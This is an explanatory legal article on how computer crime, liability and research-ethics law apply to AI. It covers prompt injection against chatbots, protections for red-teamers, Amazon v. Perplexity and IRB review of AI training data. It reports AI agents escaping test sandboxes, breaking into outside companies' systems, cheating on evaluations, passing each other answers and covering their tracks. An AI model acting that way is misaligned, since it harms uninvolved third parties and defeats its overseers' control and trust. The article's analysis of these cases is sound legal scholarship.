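The US Supreme Court settled most of this in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, searched a police database for a licence plate in return for about $5,000, in what turned out to be an FBI sting. He logged in with valid credentials but knew that department policy forbade personal use. A jury convicted him, and the judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison.

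The justices reversed the conviction by six votes to three, mostly on the wording of the statute. A person exceeds authorised access by obtaining information that they are "not entitled so to obtain". The majority read "so" as referring back to the use of a computer that the person may access. An employee who may open Folder Y does not commit a crime under the CFAA by taking a file from it for a bad reason, but does by taking a file from Folder X, which is closed to that employee. This is true even if the employee could have asked for a paper copy of the file. The Court called this a "gates-up-or-down inquiry", in which a user either can or cannot enter the system, and either can or cannot enter an area within it.

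The Court said the government's reading would have criminalized a "breathtaking amount of commonplace computer activity", as quoted in Akin Gump's *Landmark Supreme Court Decision on Federal Anti-Hacking Law*. The majority also noted that the statute defines damage and loss in terms of technological harm, such as corrupted files, and Van Buren's search had not harmed the database.

But the Court did not decide whether a gate has to be technical, like a password, or whether a contract or policy can be one, as lawyers writing on Mondaq pointed out in 2022.

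### Which attacks on a model are crimes

A year before the decision, *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (Siva Kumar, Penney and colleagues, 2020) examined the legal position of a paying user of an image-recognition service who breaks its terms or misuses it. It compared the broad reading of exceeding authorised access with the narrow one, which requires the user to get past a barrier. The table summarises the results.

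| What the user manages to do | Access offence, narrow reading | Access offence, broad reading | Damage offence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get a wrong answer from the model | No | No | No |
| Infer private training data | No | Possible | No |
| Copy the model from its answers | No | Possible | No |
| Put the model to a use its owner did not intend | No | Yes | Yes |
| Corrupt the data the model learns from | No | Possible | Yes |
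| Tamper with a model before others download it | Yes | Yes | Possible |
| Exploit an ordinary software flaw underneath it | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Siva Kumar and colleagues predicted that the Supreme Court would choose something close to the narrow reading, and it did in *Van Buren*. Under that reading, they find a violation only where the attacker tampers with software or exploits a flaw in it, as hackers did in the 1980s. A person who only sends queries doesn't commit the access offence, whatever the terms of service say. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) draws the same conclusion from *Van Buren* about people who break an AI company's terms.

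Albert, Penney and Siva Kumar, who wrote the 2020 analysis with a fourth author, were less sure four years later. By then companies had released chatbots with hidden instructions and safety filters, which look more like gates than anything in an image classifier. In *Ignore Safety Directions. Violate the CFAA?* (2024), they think there is a reasonable case that using text to get past those instructions violates the CFAA, but that courts could also read the statute more narrowly.

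### Applying the elements to someone who only types

Access is easy to establish if the lender's customer types the message, because the customer is using a chatbot that runs on an internet-connected computer. It is harder to establish if an innocent person asks the model to read a document containing the text, because that person did the accessing without knowing what was in the document. Cornell Policy Review's *Ignore Prior Instructions* argues that under a strict reading of *Van Buren* such an attack can succeed without anyone exceeding their authorised access.

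Authorisation is the hard part. Someone who logs in to the lender's internal chatbot with a stolen password has no permission at all, and nearly any information they get will complete the offence. A customer using the public chatbot has permission to be there, so under *Van Buren* the prosecutor must show that the customer obtained something from an area that was closed to them. The Court's examples were files, folders and databases. It is unclear whether a language model has areas in this sense, such as one for the box the customer types into and another for the hidden instructions.

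Albert and colleagues find support in the opinion for two answers. In some passages, the Court describes exceeding access as entering a forbidden part of the system. The customer never does this, and only tricks the model into revealing secrets. Elsewhere, the Court describes it as obtaining information located in an off-limits area, which doesn't seem to require entering that area. On that view, the customer may be guilty as soon as the secrets appear on the screen. Albert and colleagues also suggest that treating the whole model as one database would widen liability. It could just as easily narrow liability, because a customer who is allowed to query a database with no separate areas has not reached anything off limits.

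The closest precedent is a hacker typing database commands into a web form that asks for a name. The law professor Orin Kerr considers this illegal under the CFAA because it goes against the form's intended function. But a chatbot's function is much broader than the form's, since it is meant to respond to whatever people write.

A deeper problem with treating a chatbot's refusal as a gate is that refusals are inconsistent. A password check applies a written rule and gives the same result every time, but refusal is learned behaviour, so the model may decline one wording and answer another, or answer the same wording on a second try. If it declines a question 97 times out of 100, a judge would have to decide whether the gate was down for a customer who got one of the other three answers. *Van Buren* works well for folders because an administrator decided beforehand who could open each one and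 recorded those decisions. The lender has no such record for its model. It could restore a clear boundary by keeping customers' details out of the model and storing them in an ordinary database behind a login.

Prosecutors can easily prove that the customer meant to send the message, but it is difficult to prove that the customer meant to enter a forbidden area when lawyers disagree about whether there is one. The UK offence explicitly requires the prosecution to prove that the defendant knew the access was unauthorised. Intent raises a different problem when a model breaks in without anyone asking it to, as the law firm Ballard Spahr (2026) describes OpenAI's models doing to the AI company Hugging Face.

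The last element depends on what the text did. A customer who gets the chatbot to disclose real account details has obtained information, although a prosecutor would have to check that the model didn't invent them. Disclosure alone is not damage, because courts generally require harm to the data or the system, but they have set a low bar for that harm. In one case, a union's flood of emails and calls to a company counted as damage because it reduced the company's ability to use its own systems. Albert and colleagues therefore think that text which degrades the model for other users could qualify. Their view is more cautious than the 2020 analysis, in which putting a model to an unintended use was enough. It may be hard to prove that the text caused the change, since large models sometimes behave in ways their developers did not expect.

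Albert and colleagues go further and suggest that a company's clean-up costs could be enough for one version of the damage offence. This looks like a mistake, because the statute requires "damage and loss" for that version, so costs alone should not be enough.

A defendant could also raise free speech. In 2008 Boston's transit authority argued that a conference talk by MIT students on how to ride the subway for free amounted to sending a harmful command to a computer. The judge doubted this, but the parties settled before any ruling. Albert and colleagues think a prosecution over a plain English sentence would probably fail constitutional review, though a court could decide that a sentence written to operate a machine is closer to computer code.

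Companies have already described typed text as hacking. In 2024 OpenAI, defending a copyright suit by the *New York Times*, told a federal court that the newspaper had "hacked" ChatGPT with deceptive prompts. The following year OpenEvidence, a medical AI company, sued a competitor under the CFAA and other laws, alleging that the competitor had tricked OpenEvidence's model into revealing its instructions.

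### What protects people who test models

Researchers who test models for weaknesses enter many of the same prompts as attackers. *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025) notes that the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) has no exemption for research, but finds that the risk of federal prosecution has eased. Researchers who run a model on their own computer do not risk liability under the CFAA because they access nobody else's machine. This gives researchers a legal reason to test downloadable models rather than the commercial ones that most people use.

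In May 2022 the US Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research. *Department of Justice Announces New Policy for Charging Cases* defines this as accessing a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a "security flaw or vulnerability" in good faith. A researcher who checks whether the lender's chatbot leaks account details fits the definition, but one who checks whether it gives women worse advice than men probably doesn't, because bias is not a security flaw in the ordinary sense. Tests of whether a model will produce racist text probably don't fit either. The definition mentions safety only in a condition about how researchers use their results.

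The gap matters less than it seems, because a researcher with an ordinary account who asks a model many questions probably commits no offence after *Van Buren*. A federal judge had reached a similar result in 2020 for academics who planned to break websites' terms in order to study them. The policy would matter to researchers who get past a block. If the lender bans a tester's account and the tester opens another, the lender can argue that the tester no longer has authorized access. In 2016 a federal appeals court accepted a similar argument from Facebook against a company that kept using its site after Facebook told it to stop. Amazon has made much the same argument under the CFAA against the AI company Perplexity.

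The department can also change the policy whenever it likes. Lawyers noted on JD Supra that the policy does not affect civil suits. An AI company that dislikes a tester's findings can still sue or threaten to.

The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 forbids people to break digital locks on copyrighted works, but the Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions every three years. Security researchers already had one, and supporters of AI testing asked for another to cover research on bias and other harmful output. The Justice Department backed the idea, but the Librarian refused in October 2024 on the Copyright Office's advice. The Office thought that the researchers' difficulties came mainly from companies' control over their own platforms, such as account bans, and that an exemption would not remove them. The refusal was a setback for the researchers, but the Office's reasoning suggests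 that most of their work did not break the rule in the first place.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposed that AI companies voluntarily commit not to take legal action against good-faith research that follows established practice for disclosing flaws, and not to close the accounts of researchers who do it. Longpre and colleagues considered it most important that the company not be the only judge of good faith, as it was under the terms Meta and Anthropic then used. More than 350 other researchers and experts signed a letter in support.

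The account commitment is valuable because an account ban is the one event that could plausibly turn a tester into a trespasser. But a promise binds only the company that makes it. Albert and colleagues support such promises and also want Congress to narrow the CFAA, which would be a more durable protection.

### Reform in the UK

British researchers have less protection, because the 1990 act contains no defence for security research and the government has been slow to add one. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, promised a statutory defence for people who find and report vulnerabilities if they follow certain safeguards, according to Computing's *Government to reform Computer Misuse Act*. But in February 2026 he described an "ongoing review", according to Parallel Parliament's *Cybersecurity* (2026). The next day the opposition asked a parliamentary committee to require a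 review, within a year of a cyber security bill becoming law, of whether a defence is needed. TheyWorkForYou's *New Clause 18* (2026) reproduces the debate.

In May 2026 the government put reform of the act into its National Security Bill. Jen Ellis, a cyber policy consultant who advises the government, told The Record that the proposal was "much narrower" than the legal defence that researchers had hoped for. Sabeen Malik of the security company Rapid7 told Computer Weekly that defenders now need to use AI agents to attack their own systems, which the 1990 act's broad ban on unauthorised access was not designed to allow. Poireault (2026), in *Police Chiefs Cite TfL Hack in Push for Cybercrime Risk Orders*, reports that two police leaders used the prosecution over the hacking of Transport for London to argue for new orders that would give police more power over cybercriminals.

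Even a generous version of the promised defence would protect only people who look for vulnerabilities, as the American policy does. Someone testing a chatbot for bias would still have to argue either that bias is a vulnerability or that the 1990 act never covered the test.

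## Computer crime law and AI agents that break in on their own

Someone who tricks a chatbot means to do something to a computer, but an AI agent can break into a computer that no person chose, while working on a task that did not seem to require a break-in. Courts first dealt with a program that did more than its author wanted in one of the earliest trials under the CFAA, that of a graduate student who had disabled thousands of machines by mistake.

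### The student and the worm

On 2 November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year student at Cornell, released a worm, a program that copies itself from computer to computer. Morris wanted to show how weak security was on the early internet, and designed the worm to use little of each machine's processing time. Before copying itself, the worm checked whether a computer already had a copy. An administrator could have kept it out by making the computer always report that it had one, so Morris programmed the worm to copy itself one time in seven even when the computer reported a copy.

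Morris badly underestimated how often the worm would contact the same computer. A computer contacted 70 times would pick up about ten extra copies, each of which then contacted other computers. Machines at universities, military sites and medical research centres slowed down or crashed. Morris and a friend sent anonymous instructions for killing the worm, but the network was too clogged for the message to arrive in time. Dealing with the worm cost each site between $200 and more than $53,000.

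A jury convicted Morris under a provision that punished anyone who "intentionally accesses" certain computers without authorisation and causes damage by doing so. Morris argued that "intentionally" applied to the damage too. In *United States v. Morris* (1991) a federal appeals court disagreed, noting that the 1984 version of the law had repeated the required state of mind before the words about damage and that Congress dropped the repetition in 1986. The prosecutors therefore had to prove that Morris meant to get into the computers, but not that he meant to crash them. His sentence was three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050.

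Morris also argued that he had legitimate accounts at Cornell, Harvard and Berkeley, so at worst he had gone beyond his permission. This argument failed because the worm got into machines where he had no account by guessing passwords and exploiting flaws in two common programs, neither of which he used for its intended function.

Congress later divided the damage provision into three offences: causing damage on purpose, causing it recklessly, and causing it regardless of intent. The last two still apply only to a person who intentionally accessed a computer without permission, so the court's distinction between access and damage remains in the law.

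The court could separate access from damage because Morris had written the code that broke into the machines. The program contained every method the worm used to get in, which was very strong evidence that he intended the access. The worm ran exactly as written, but Morris misjudged the effect of thousands of copies running at once.

An AI agent can depart from its user's wishes when it gains access to a system, before it does any damage. Suppose a lender asks an agent to confirm that loan applicants have the jobs they claim, without specifying how. The agent finds that a payroll company's records require a login, comes across a leaked password online and uses it. The login resulted from learned behaviour that no programmer wrote and the lender didn't request. Nobody intended the access, and under *Morris* a prosecutor must still prove that intent, though not an intent to cause damage.

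### Amazon and the shopping assistant

The first appeals court to apply the CFAA to an AI agent had an easier case, because a person had asked for the access. Perplexity, an AI search company, makes a browser called Comet with an optional assistant that can shop for users. Amazon sued under the CFAA and a similar California law in November 2025, after Perplexity refused to keep the assistant off Amazon's site, as The Fashion Law recounts in *Can Companies Use Anti-Hacking Laws to Stop AI Shopping Agents?*.

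Amazon argued that a customer's permission was not the same as Amazon's. A customer could let the assistant into an account, but the account was on Amazon's computers, behind a password, and Amazon had told Perplexity to stay out. The best precedent was *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016). As Jones Day explains in *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), Facebook won even though users had willingly shared their logins with Power Ventures, which it had shut out.

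According to Bloomberg Law's *Ninth Circuit Weighs AI Shopping Fraud Case* (2026), Amazon also complained that the assistant did not disclose when it was shopping for someone and that it sent sensitive data to Perplexity's servers. Perplexity replied that Amazon wanted an "alarming expansion" of a law that Congress had aimed at "breaking and entering".

On 9 March 2026 a federal judge in California granted Amazon a preliminary injunction against Perplexity, an order that applies while the lawsuit continues. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the judge thought Amazon would probably win because it had not authorised Perplexity's access, even if its customers had. The order never took effect because the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, paused it on 17 March, the day it was due to start, according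 to Bloomberg Government's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

On 4 August the Ninth Circuit threw out the injunction. The judges first held that "whoever", the word that opens the statute, means a person, and that the assistant, however advanced, is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", in a passage quoted by the law firm ZwillGen. Because a tool can't commit the offence, the court had to decide whose tool the assistant was.

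The judges based their answer on how Comet works. The assistant operates through a browser on the user's own computer. Perplexity's servers send it instructions for navigating Amazon.com, but the browser itself contacts Amazon. According to the opinion, as quoted in Chat GPT Is Eating the World (2026), the assistant cannot "operate wholly independently" of the user's direction and Perplexity's instructions. The judges concluded that the user, not Perplexity, accesses Amazon, though Perplexity helps.

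Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) notes that they also worried Amazon's theory could expose ordinary users to criminal liability. The Supreme Court had a similar worry in *Van Buren*, the case about a police sergeant's licence plate search.

The California law is broader, but the result was the same. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), on Eric Goldman's blog, quotes the court's view that the question is still about "the person accessing or causing the access". Amazon could reasonably have hoped that phrase would help its case, since a company whose servers direct a browser to its next step has some part in causing the access.

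The digital rights group EFF, which had filed a brief in the case, called the result legally and technically right because users operate the assistant. That seems correct, but the location of the computer can't be the whole reason. Once Morris's worm had spread, many of the machines contacting new victims belonged to earlier victims, and nobody thought those owners had accessed the new machines. Amazon's customers are different because they told the assistant what to do.

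The distinction will matter for other products. An assistant can run on its maker's servers instead of the customer's computer, and JOLT Digest, a Harvard law publication, notes that agents are moving that way. A customer who asks such an assistant to buy a toaster gives the same order as a Comet user, but the maker's computer contacts Amazon. Cooley warns that makers of these agents face more risk. *Power Ventures* would also be a closer precedent, because Power used its own computers to reach Facebook.

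The judges ruled only that Amazon was unlikely to prove access, so they didn't have to decide whether Amazon could withdraw a permission that its customers had given. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) adds that they left open claims under tort law, which covers civil wrongs such as negligence and trespass. Amazon disagreed with the ruling and was considering its next steps, according to PYMNTS's *Ninth Circuit Narrows CFAA Reach in Perplexity Agentic Commerce Ruling*, and the lawsuit went back to the district court.

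### Break-ins that no user asked for

The more difficult case had already happened by the time of the ruling. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped an isolated test environment and broken into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking skills, and the agents broke in to cheat on the test. About 1,200 agents took part, and they tried to take data and covered their tracks, according to a Taiwanese news report by 葉 (2026), *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*.

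On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had also gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' live systems during cybersecurity evaluations. It first counted three organisations, and by late September the number of incidents was four, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Examines Legal Gaps After AI Agent Cyberattacks* (2026), a summary of the magazine's reporting. Outside researchers had meanwhile discovered two break-ins from May, in which OpenAI agents took over RubyGems, a code-sharing platform, and a German wiki to pass each other test answers. Google confirmed that its Gemini model had hacked other companies.

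No person at any of these companies told an agent to attack an outsider. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler points out that the early incidents, including one that the UK's AI Security Institute reported on 4 August, all happened in evaluations with reduced safeguards or permissive conditions, not in products that customers were using. Companies will probably argue in their defence that the public never had access to models set up like that. This may not help them much, because a company that loosens a model's safeguards and then tests how well it hacks has more reason than anyone else to expect a break-in.

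Lawyers soon asked whether the CFAA applies to such a company, as Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) did in *AI Gone Rogue*. Most of the elements look easier to prove against OpenAI than against Perplexity. The agents worked for OpenAI, on OpenAI's test, so if an agent is a tool, OpenAI was using it, not a customer. Nobody at Hugging Face had given permission. Proving that the agents obtained information would depend on the logs. The remaining element is intent.

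### Whose state of mind

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, argued for blaming OpenAI before a Senate subcommittee on 30 September. He said that if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee" in any long report on what happened at the company, the result would read like "a criminal indictment containing the defendant's own confession of guilt". *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) compares this argument with the views of several other lawyers.

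The substitution is a good test of conduct because it shows that the agents did things for which a person would go to prison. But it also adds a state of mind, which the real report lacks. When an employee breaks the law on the job, partly to benefit the company, American law can treat the employee's intent as the company's own. After the Amazon ruling, an agent is a tool, at least in the Ninth Circuit, so it has no intent for the law to attribute to the company. Ohm seems to accept this. According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), he told the same hearing that the need to prove intent, a standard written for human perpetrators, could limit the use of hacking laws.

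Leonard Bailey, who used to lead the cybersecurity unit in the Justice Department's computer crime section, told Johnson that under the current statute, "I would not be looking at a CFAA charge". The department instructs prosecutors to be ready to prove that the defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorised. If the staff running a test believe their agents are safely inside a sandbox, they know of no such facts. Bailey also doubted that an amendment would help much, because laws like the CFAA are supposed to be neutral about technology.

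A stronger argument for the prosecution is based on what companies know now. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at the firm Rimon, thinks only the first company to have such an incident can say it didn't know its agents could do this, and that after the second, third or fourth incident, another break-in is at least "knowing".

Knowledge isn't enough for the main access offence. In 1986 Congress replaced "knowingly" with "intentionally" so that the law would focus on people who clearly meant to enter without permission. Companies also know only in general that their agents might break in, which is closer to recklessness than to intent. Similarly, a haulage firm with a thousand trucks can be nearly certain that one of its drivers will cause a crash this year, but nobody would say that the firm intended it.

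A prosecutor would have a better case against staff who watched the break-in happen. If an engineer saw from live logs that the agents had reached a stranger's server, understood that nobody had allowed it and let them continue to see the result, that engineer would have known the facts that made the access unauthorised. The defence could still say that failing to stop an agent differs from sending one, but the prosecutor would have a real argument. That risk of liability gives companies an awkward reason to monitor their agents less closely. Nothing in the public accounts suggests that anyone at OpenAI or Anthropic watched and did nothing.

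### Suing the company instead

Kajunju's point is more useful in a civil lawsuit. Victims would most likely sue for negligence, the failure to take reasonable care to prevent foreseeable harm. They wouldn't have to show that anyone intended the harm, and the Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* notes that each new incident makes the next easier to call foreseeable. Ohm is fairly optimistic about negligence suits and also thinks that the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, could act.

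A California law discussed in Baker McKenzie's *Legal Accountability for AI Agents* (2026) already bars one likely defence, that the AI caused the harm autonomously. A plaintiff must still prove the rest of the case, which can be difficult after a break-in. Many American courts don't award damages for negligence when the only loss is money, and the cost of investigating an intrusion and rebuilding servers may count as purely financial loss.

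The White House would rather rely on lawsuits than on new rules, although experts doubt that current US law covers rogue agents (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). Lawsuits also require a willing plaintiff, and Hugging Face chose not to sue OpenAI, according to MIT Technology Review. If that is typical, courts will get few chances to work out what reasonable care means for an agent. The CLAIM Act, a bill from Representative Lori Trahan, would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

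### The AI Agent Accountability Act

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, want to change the CFAA. Their AI Agent Accountability Act, announced on 1 October 2026, would make both the operators and the developers of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking. The US Attorney General and state attorneys general could bring cases. Murphy said that executives could go to prison.

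Most cases under the bill would depend on the defendant's state of mind, and accounts of what the bill requires differ. Shortly before the announcement, Roll Call reported that Hawley's plan would make AI firms liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. Ye later wrote for the Taiwanese site that operators are liable if they know that the agent will "recklessly" cause damage or loss through hacking, and that developers are liable if they fail to put reasonable safeguards in place and knew, or should have known, that the agent could hack.

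"Should have known" is a negligence standard, so a developer could be guilty without having noticed the danger. Congress rarely makes ordinary negligence a crime. One exception is the Clean Water Act, under which a careless discharge of pollutants can be criminal.

The test of what a developer knew would also decide few cases, because the leading AI companies test their models for hacking skills and could hardly deny knowing about them. Trials would depend on whether the safeguards were reasonable, and few accepted standards exist for that. A separate House bill, which Axios covered in *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026), would have the US standards agency write some within a year.

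The wording about operators is also hard to apply. Recklessness means ignoring a known risk, and an agent that is legally a tool can't be reckless. A court would probably ask whether the operator knew of a serious risk and went ahead anyway.

The bill is not law. In Hawley's press release, as carried by Targeted News Service, the senators announced the legislation, while Graham (2026) reported in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* that they had introduced it. There has been no public sign of progress since. If the bill has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it will have to start again.

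### One break-in under three rules

In the lender example, the agent used a leaked password to get into the payroll company's records, and the payroll company spent $400,000 investigating the break-in and restoring its systems. Whether the agent's developer has to pay depends on what happened before the release and on whether the law requires recklessness, requires negligence, or imposes strict liability, which means paying for the harm regardless of fault.

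| What the developer did before release | Recklessness | Negligence | Strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran every sensible test, found nothing and installed the usual limits | Doesn't pay | Doesn't pay | Pays |
| Skipped a common test that would have exposed the problem | Doesn't pay | Pays | Pays |
| Saw the agent use leaked passwords in 3 of 200 test runs and released it unchanged | Pays | Pays | Pays |

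The wording of the Hawley-Murphy bill matters for the developer in the middle row, which is liable if the test is "should have known" but not if the test is recklessness. The lender, which only asked for employment checks, would probably not be liable under either test.

A recklessness standard can put developers who test their models at a disadvantage. The developer in the bottom row is liable because it tested its model, while the one in the middle row avoids liability because it didn't. Courts can treat a deliberate refusal to find out as knowledge, which helps, but it is hard to prove that a company skipped a test in order to stay ignorant. This was less of a problem for written software, because an investigator could read the code afterwards. Developers learn about a trained model mostly through evaluations, so a rule that bases liability on knowledge gives them a reason to run fewer.

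A well-known formula for negligence, from a 1947 opinion by the judge Learned Hand, compares the burden of a precaution with the harm it should prevent. Skipping the precaution is careless if

B < P × L,

where B is its cost, P is how much it lowers the chance of an accident and L is the loss if one happens. Suppose the agent has a 5% chance each year of causing the $400,000 break-in. A filter that stops it from using passwords it finds online costs $8,000 a year and cuts the chance to 1%. The filter prevents an expected loss of 0.04 × $400,000 = $16,000 a year, so a developer that goes without it is negligent. A second safeguard costs $10,000 and cuts the chance from 1% to 0.5%. That prevents only $2,000 of expected loss, so the developer may leave it out.

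Strict liability leads a sensible developer to the same choices as negligence. The developer buys the filter, because $8,000 is less than the $16,000 it would otherwise expect to pay, and still leaves out the second safeguard. The rules differ in who bears the remaining 1% risk, an expected loss of $4,000 a year. Under negligence the payroll company bears it, although it had no dealings with the developer and gained nothing from the agent, while under strict liability the developer bears it and can include it in the price.

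The sums also depend on someone knowing the 5% chance. A court deciding a negligence case has to estimate it after the event, probably from evaluations that the developer designed. Under strict liability, a court can skip that estimate. The developer is best placed to make it, and loses money if it guesses too low. This is a good reason to take seriously Ohm's advice to the senators to adopt strict liability for AI developers. Strict liability makes more sense for compensation than for prison, since the developer in the top row did nothing that deserves punishment.

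Strict liability also has drawbacks. A developer that has to pay for accidents it couldn't reasonably have prevented may not release a useful agent, and a $400,000 bill is harder for small firms to absorb. Strict liability also doesn't settle which company is the developer. *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (Axios, 2026) lists a model maker, a cloud provider, a company that customised the agent and the user who gave it the task, all of whom might share the blame. If the lender had built the agent itself on a free, downloadable model, the payroll company might be able to pursue only the lender, since the model's maker may never have heard of either of them.

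## Human-subjects review and the data that models learn from

An institutional review board (IRB) reviews a study of people before it starts, whereas prosecutions and lawsuits come after the harm. In the United States, boards still do much the same job when researchers test a medical AI on patients or use a chatbot to talk to volunteers, but they rarely review projects that train models on people's photographs. The rules usually don't cover a university team that copies millions of public photographs and posts, and they have mostly never covered companies spending their own money.

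### From Tuskegee to the Common Rule

From 1932 the US Public Health Service followed about 400 Black men with syphilis around Tuskegee, Alabama, to see how the disease progressed without treatment. Its doctors told the men they had "bad blood" and kept effective treatment from them, even after penicillin became the standard cure in the 1940s. The study ended only in 1972, after a former employee, Peter Buxtun, gave the story to the press. Congress responded with the 1974 law that required IRBs and set up a national commission to work out the principles behind them.

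The commission's Belmont Report, published in 1979, set out three principles. Respect for persons means asking people for informed consent. Beneficence means weighing the risks of a study against its benefits. Justice means not placing the risks on whoever is easiest to recruit, as the Tuskegee doctors had done with poor farmers.

The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) and 15 other federal departments and agencies built the Common Rule of 1991 on these principles. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (2026), the rule stayed virtually unchanged until 2017. The agencies revised it partly because much health research by then relied on stored records and tissue samples from people the researchers might never meet. The revision took effect in July 2018, and researchers had to comply from 21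 January 2019.

### What a board does with a protocol

Suppose a university hospital with a federal grant wants to know whether a chatbot can safely advise diabetic patients about insulin. The researchers write a protocol describing who will take part, what will happen to them and what could go wrong. The steps below follow HHS's *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018). Each agency puts its own part number before the section numbers, so §109 is 45 CFR 46.109 at HHS.

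1. **Sorting.** Someone at the hospital decides whether the Common Rule covers the study and whether any of the eight exemptions in §104(d) applies. None covers experimental insulin advice.
2. **Choosing the type of review.** Under §110, the board's chair or one experienced member can approve certain studies alone if they carry no more than minimal risk. That reviewer can't reject a study, which takes the full board. Bad insulin advice can kill, so this protocol goes to the full board.
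3. **The meeting.** Under §107 a board has at least five members, including a scientist, a non-scientist and someone with no other tie to the hospital. Members with a conflicting interest may only supply information. A majority of members must attend, and a majority of those present must vote in favour.
4. **The criteria.** Under §111, members must find that the researchers have minimised the risks, that the remaining risks are reasonable given the benefits, and that the choice of patients is fair. They also check consent, safety monitoring and privacy.
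5. **The decision.** The board can approve the study, demand changes or refuse. If it refuses, it must give written reasons, and the researchers can respond.
6. **Afterwards.** The researchers need approval before they change anything, unless a patient is in immediate danger. They must report unexpected problems. The board reviews a study like this at least once a year and can suspend it.

The rule that a review board must approve any change to a study in advance suits machine learning well. If the chatbot's maker retrains the model halfway through the study, the researchers should go back to the board before patients use the new version. The rule was written with new drug doses in mind, but it also covers a system that changes between releases.

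### A model trained on public web pages

Another team at the same university, also with a federal grant, copies five million photographs and the surrounding posts from public web pages. It uses them to train a model that estimates people's income from how they look and write. The team does not contact anyone. The lender that scores loan applications might one day buy the model.

The federal grant brings the project within §101(a). The project is also research, which §102(l) defines as a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge", because the team plans to publish. A team that only wanted a working tool could argue that its project isn't research. HHS's Advisory Committee on Human Research Protections (SACHRP), a panel of outside experts, accepted this argument only for a tool that its makers will never use beyond the original dataset. A tool for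 people whose data nobody has yet collected is more like a new diagnostic test, and SACHRP's *IRB Considerations on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Human Subjects Research* (2022) concludes that it should get the same degree of oversight as one.

The research must also involve a human subject, which §102(e)(1) defines as a living individual about whom the researcher either obtains information by intervening or interacting, or obtains, uses, studies, analyses or generates "identifiable private information". The team interacts with nobody, so only the second part of the definition can apply. SACHRP concluded that the word "about" does not exclude a photograph used to teach a model about faces in general, because the drafters had not meant anyone to apply that word as a test to each piece of data.

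The project falls outside review because its photographs are not "private" information. Under §102(e)(4), information is private if it concerns behaviour that people could reasonably expect nobody to observe or record, or if they gave it for a specific purpose and could reasonably expect it not to be made public, like a medical record. A holiday photograph on an open web page meets neither condition, so the team has no human subjects under the rule, even though many of its five million photographs show people and have their names attached.

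A stricter board could argue that some of the photographs will show people who never agreed to appear online, and that a post about a friend's illness may be private to the friend. It could also cite the word "generates", which the 2018 revision added, since a model that works out a named person's income might generate private information from public material. But even if the board accepted these arguments, §104(d)(4)(i) exempts the reuse of identifiable private information that is "publicly available".

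The table compares this project with one that trains on messages from a members-only support forum, whose owner gives the team a copy.

| Question | Section | Public web pages | Members-only forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a federal agency fund or regulate the work? | §101(a) | Yes | Yes |
| Is it research? | §102(l) | Yes | Yes |
| Does the team interact or intervene? | §102(e)(1)(i) | No | No |
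| Is the information private? | §102(e)(4) | No, so the project leaves review | Yes |
| Can the team readily tell who the people are? | §102(e)(5) | Often | Yes, if it keeps the names |
| Does an exemption apply? | §104(d)(4) | Yes, even if some of it is private | Yes, if it records the messages without identities and makes no attempt to restore them |

The forum project can therefore exit review at the last row by dropping the names. If it keeps them, SACHRP expected that a board would class such a study as minimal risk, let one member review it and waive consent, because asking so many people would be impracticable. Under §109(f), the study would then not need yearly review either, unless the board decides otherwise. Even when the rule applies in full, the forum's members would probably never hear about the study.

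### The advice of July 2022

HHS had asked SACHRP how review boards should treat AI research. The members could not agree on a short description of AI, but they answered the questions and approved their advice on 21 July 2022. HHS published it as *Considerations for IRB Review of Research Involving Artificial Intelligence*. The members concluded that much AI research is "compliant but not necessarily adequately protective" of the people whose data it uses. Researchers were using the exemptions in the rules as written, but those exemptions date from before large-scale data collection was common.

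Part of the problem is that the regulation is limited by identifiability, meaning whether a researcher can readily tell whose data it is. This limit was sensible when researchers analysed one dataset at a time, but it is weak when anyone can combine several. In 1997 Latanya Sweeney, then a graduate student at MIT, found the Massachusetts governor's medical records in a dataset without names by matching birth date, sex and postcode against the voter roll. Machine learning adds a different problem, because a model can infer things people never disclosed. SACHRP asked whether researchers could now stay outside the regulation while studying "virtual subjects", patterns so close to real people that studying them hardly differs from studying identifiable records. It advised the health secretary to consider whether identifiability was still a useful limit.

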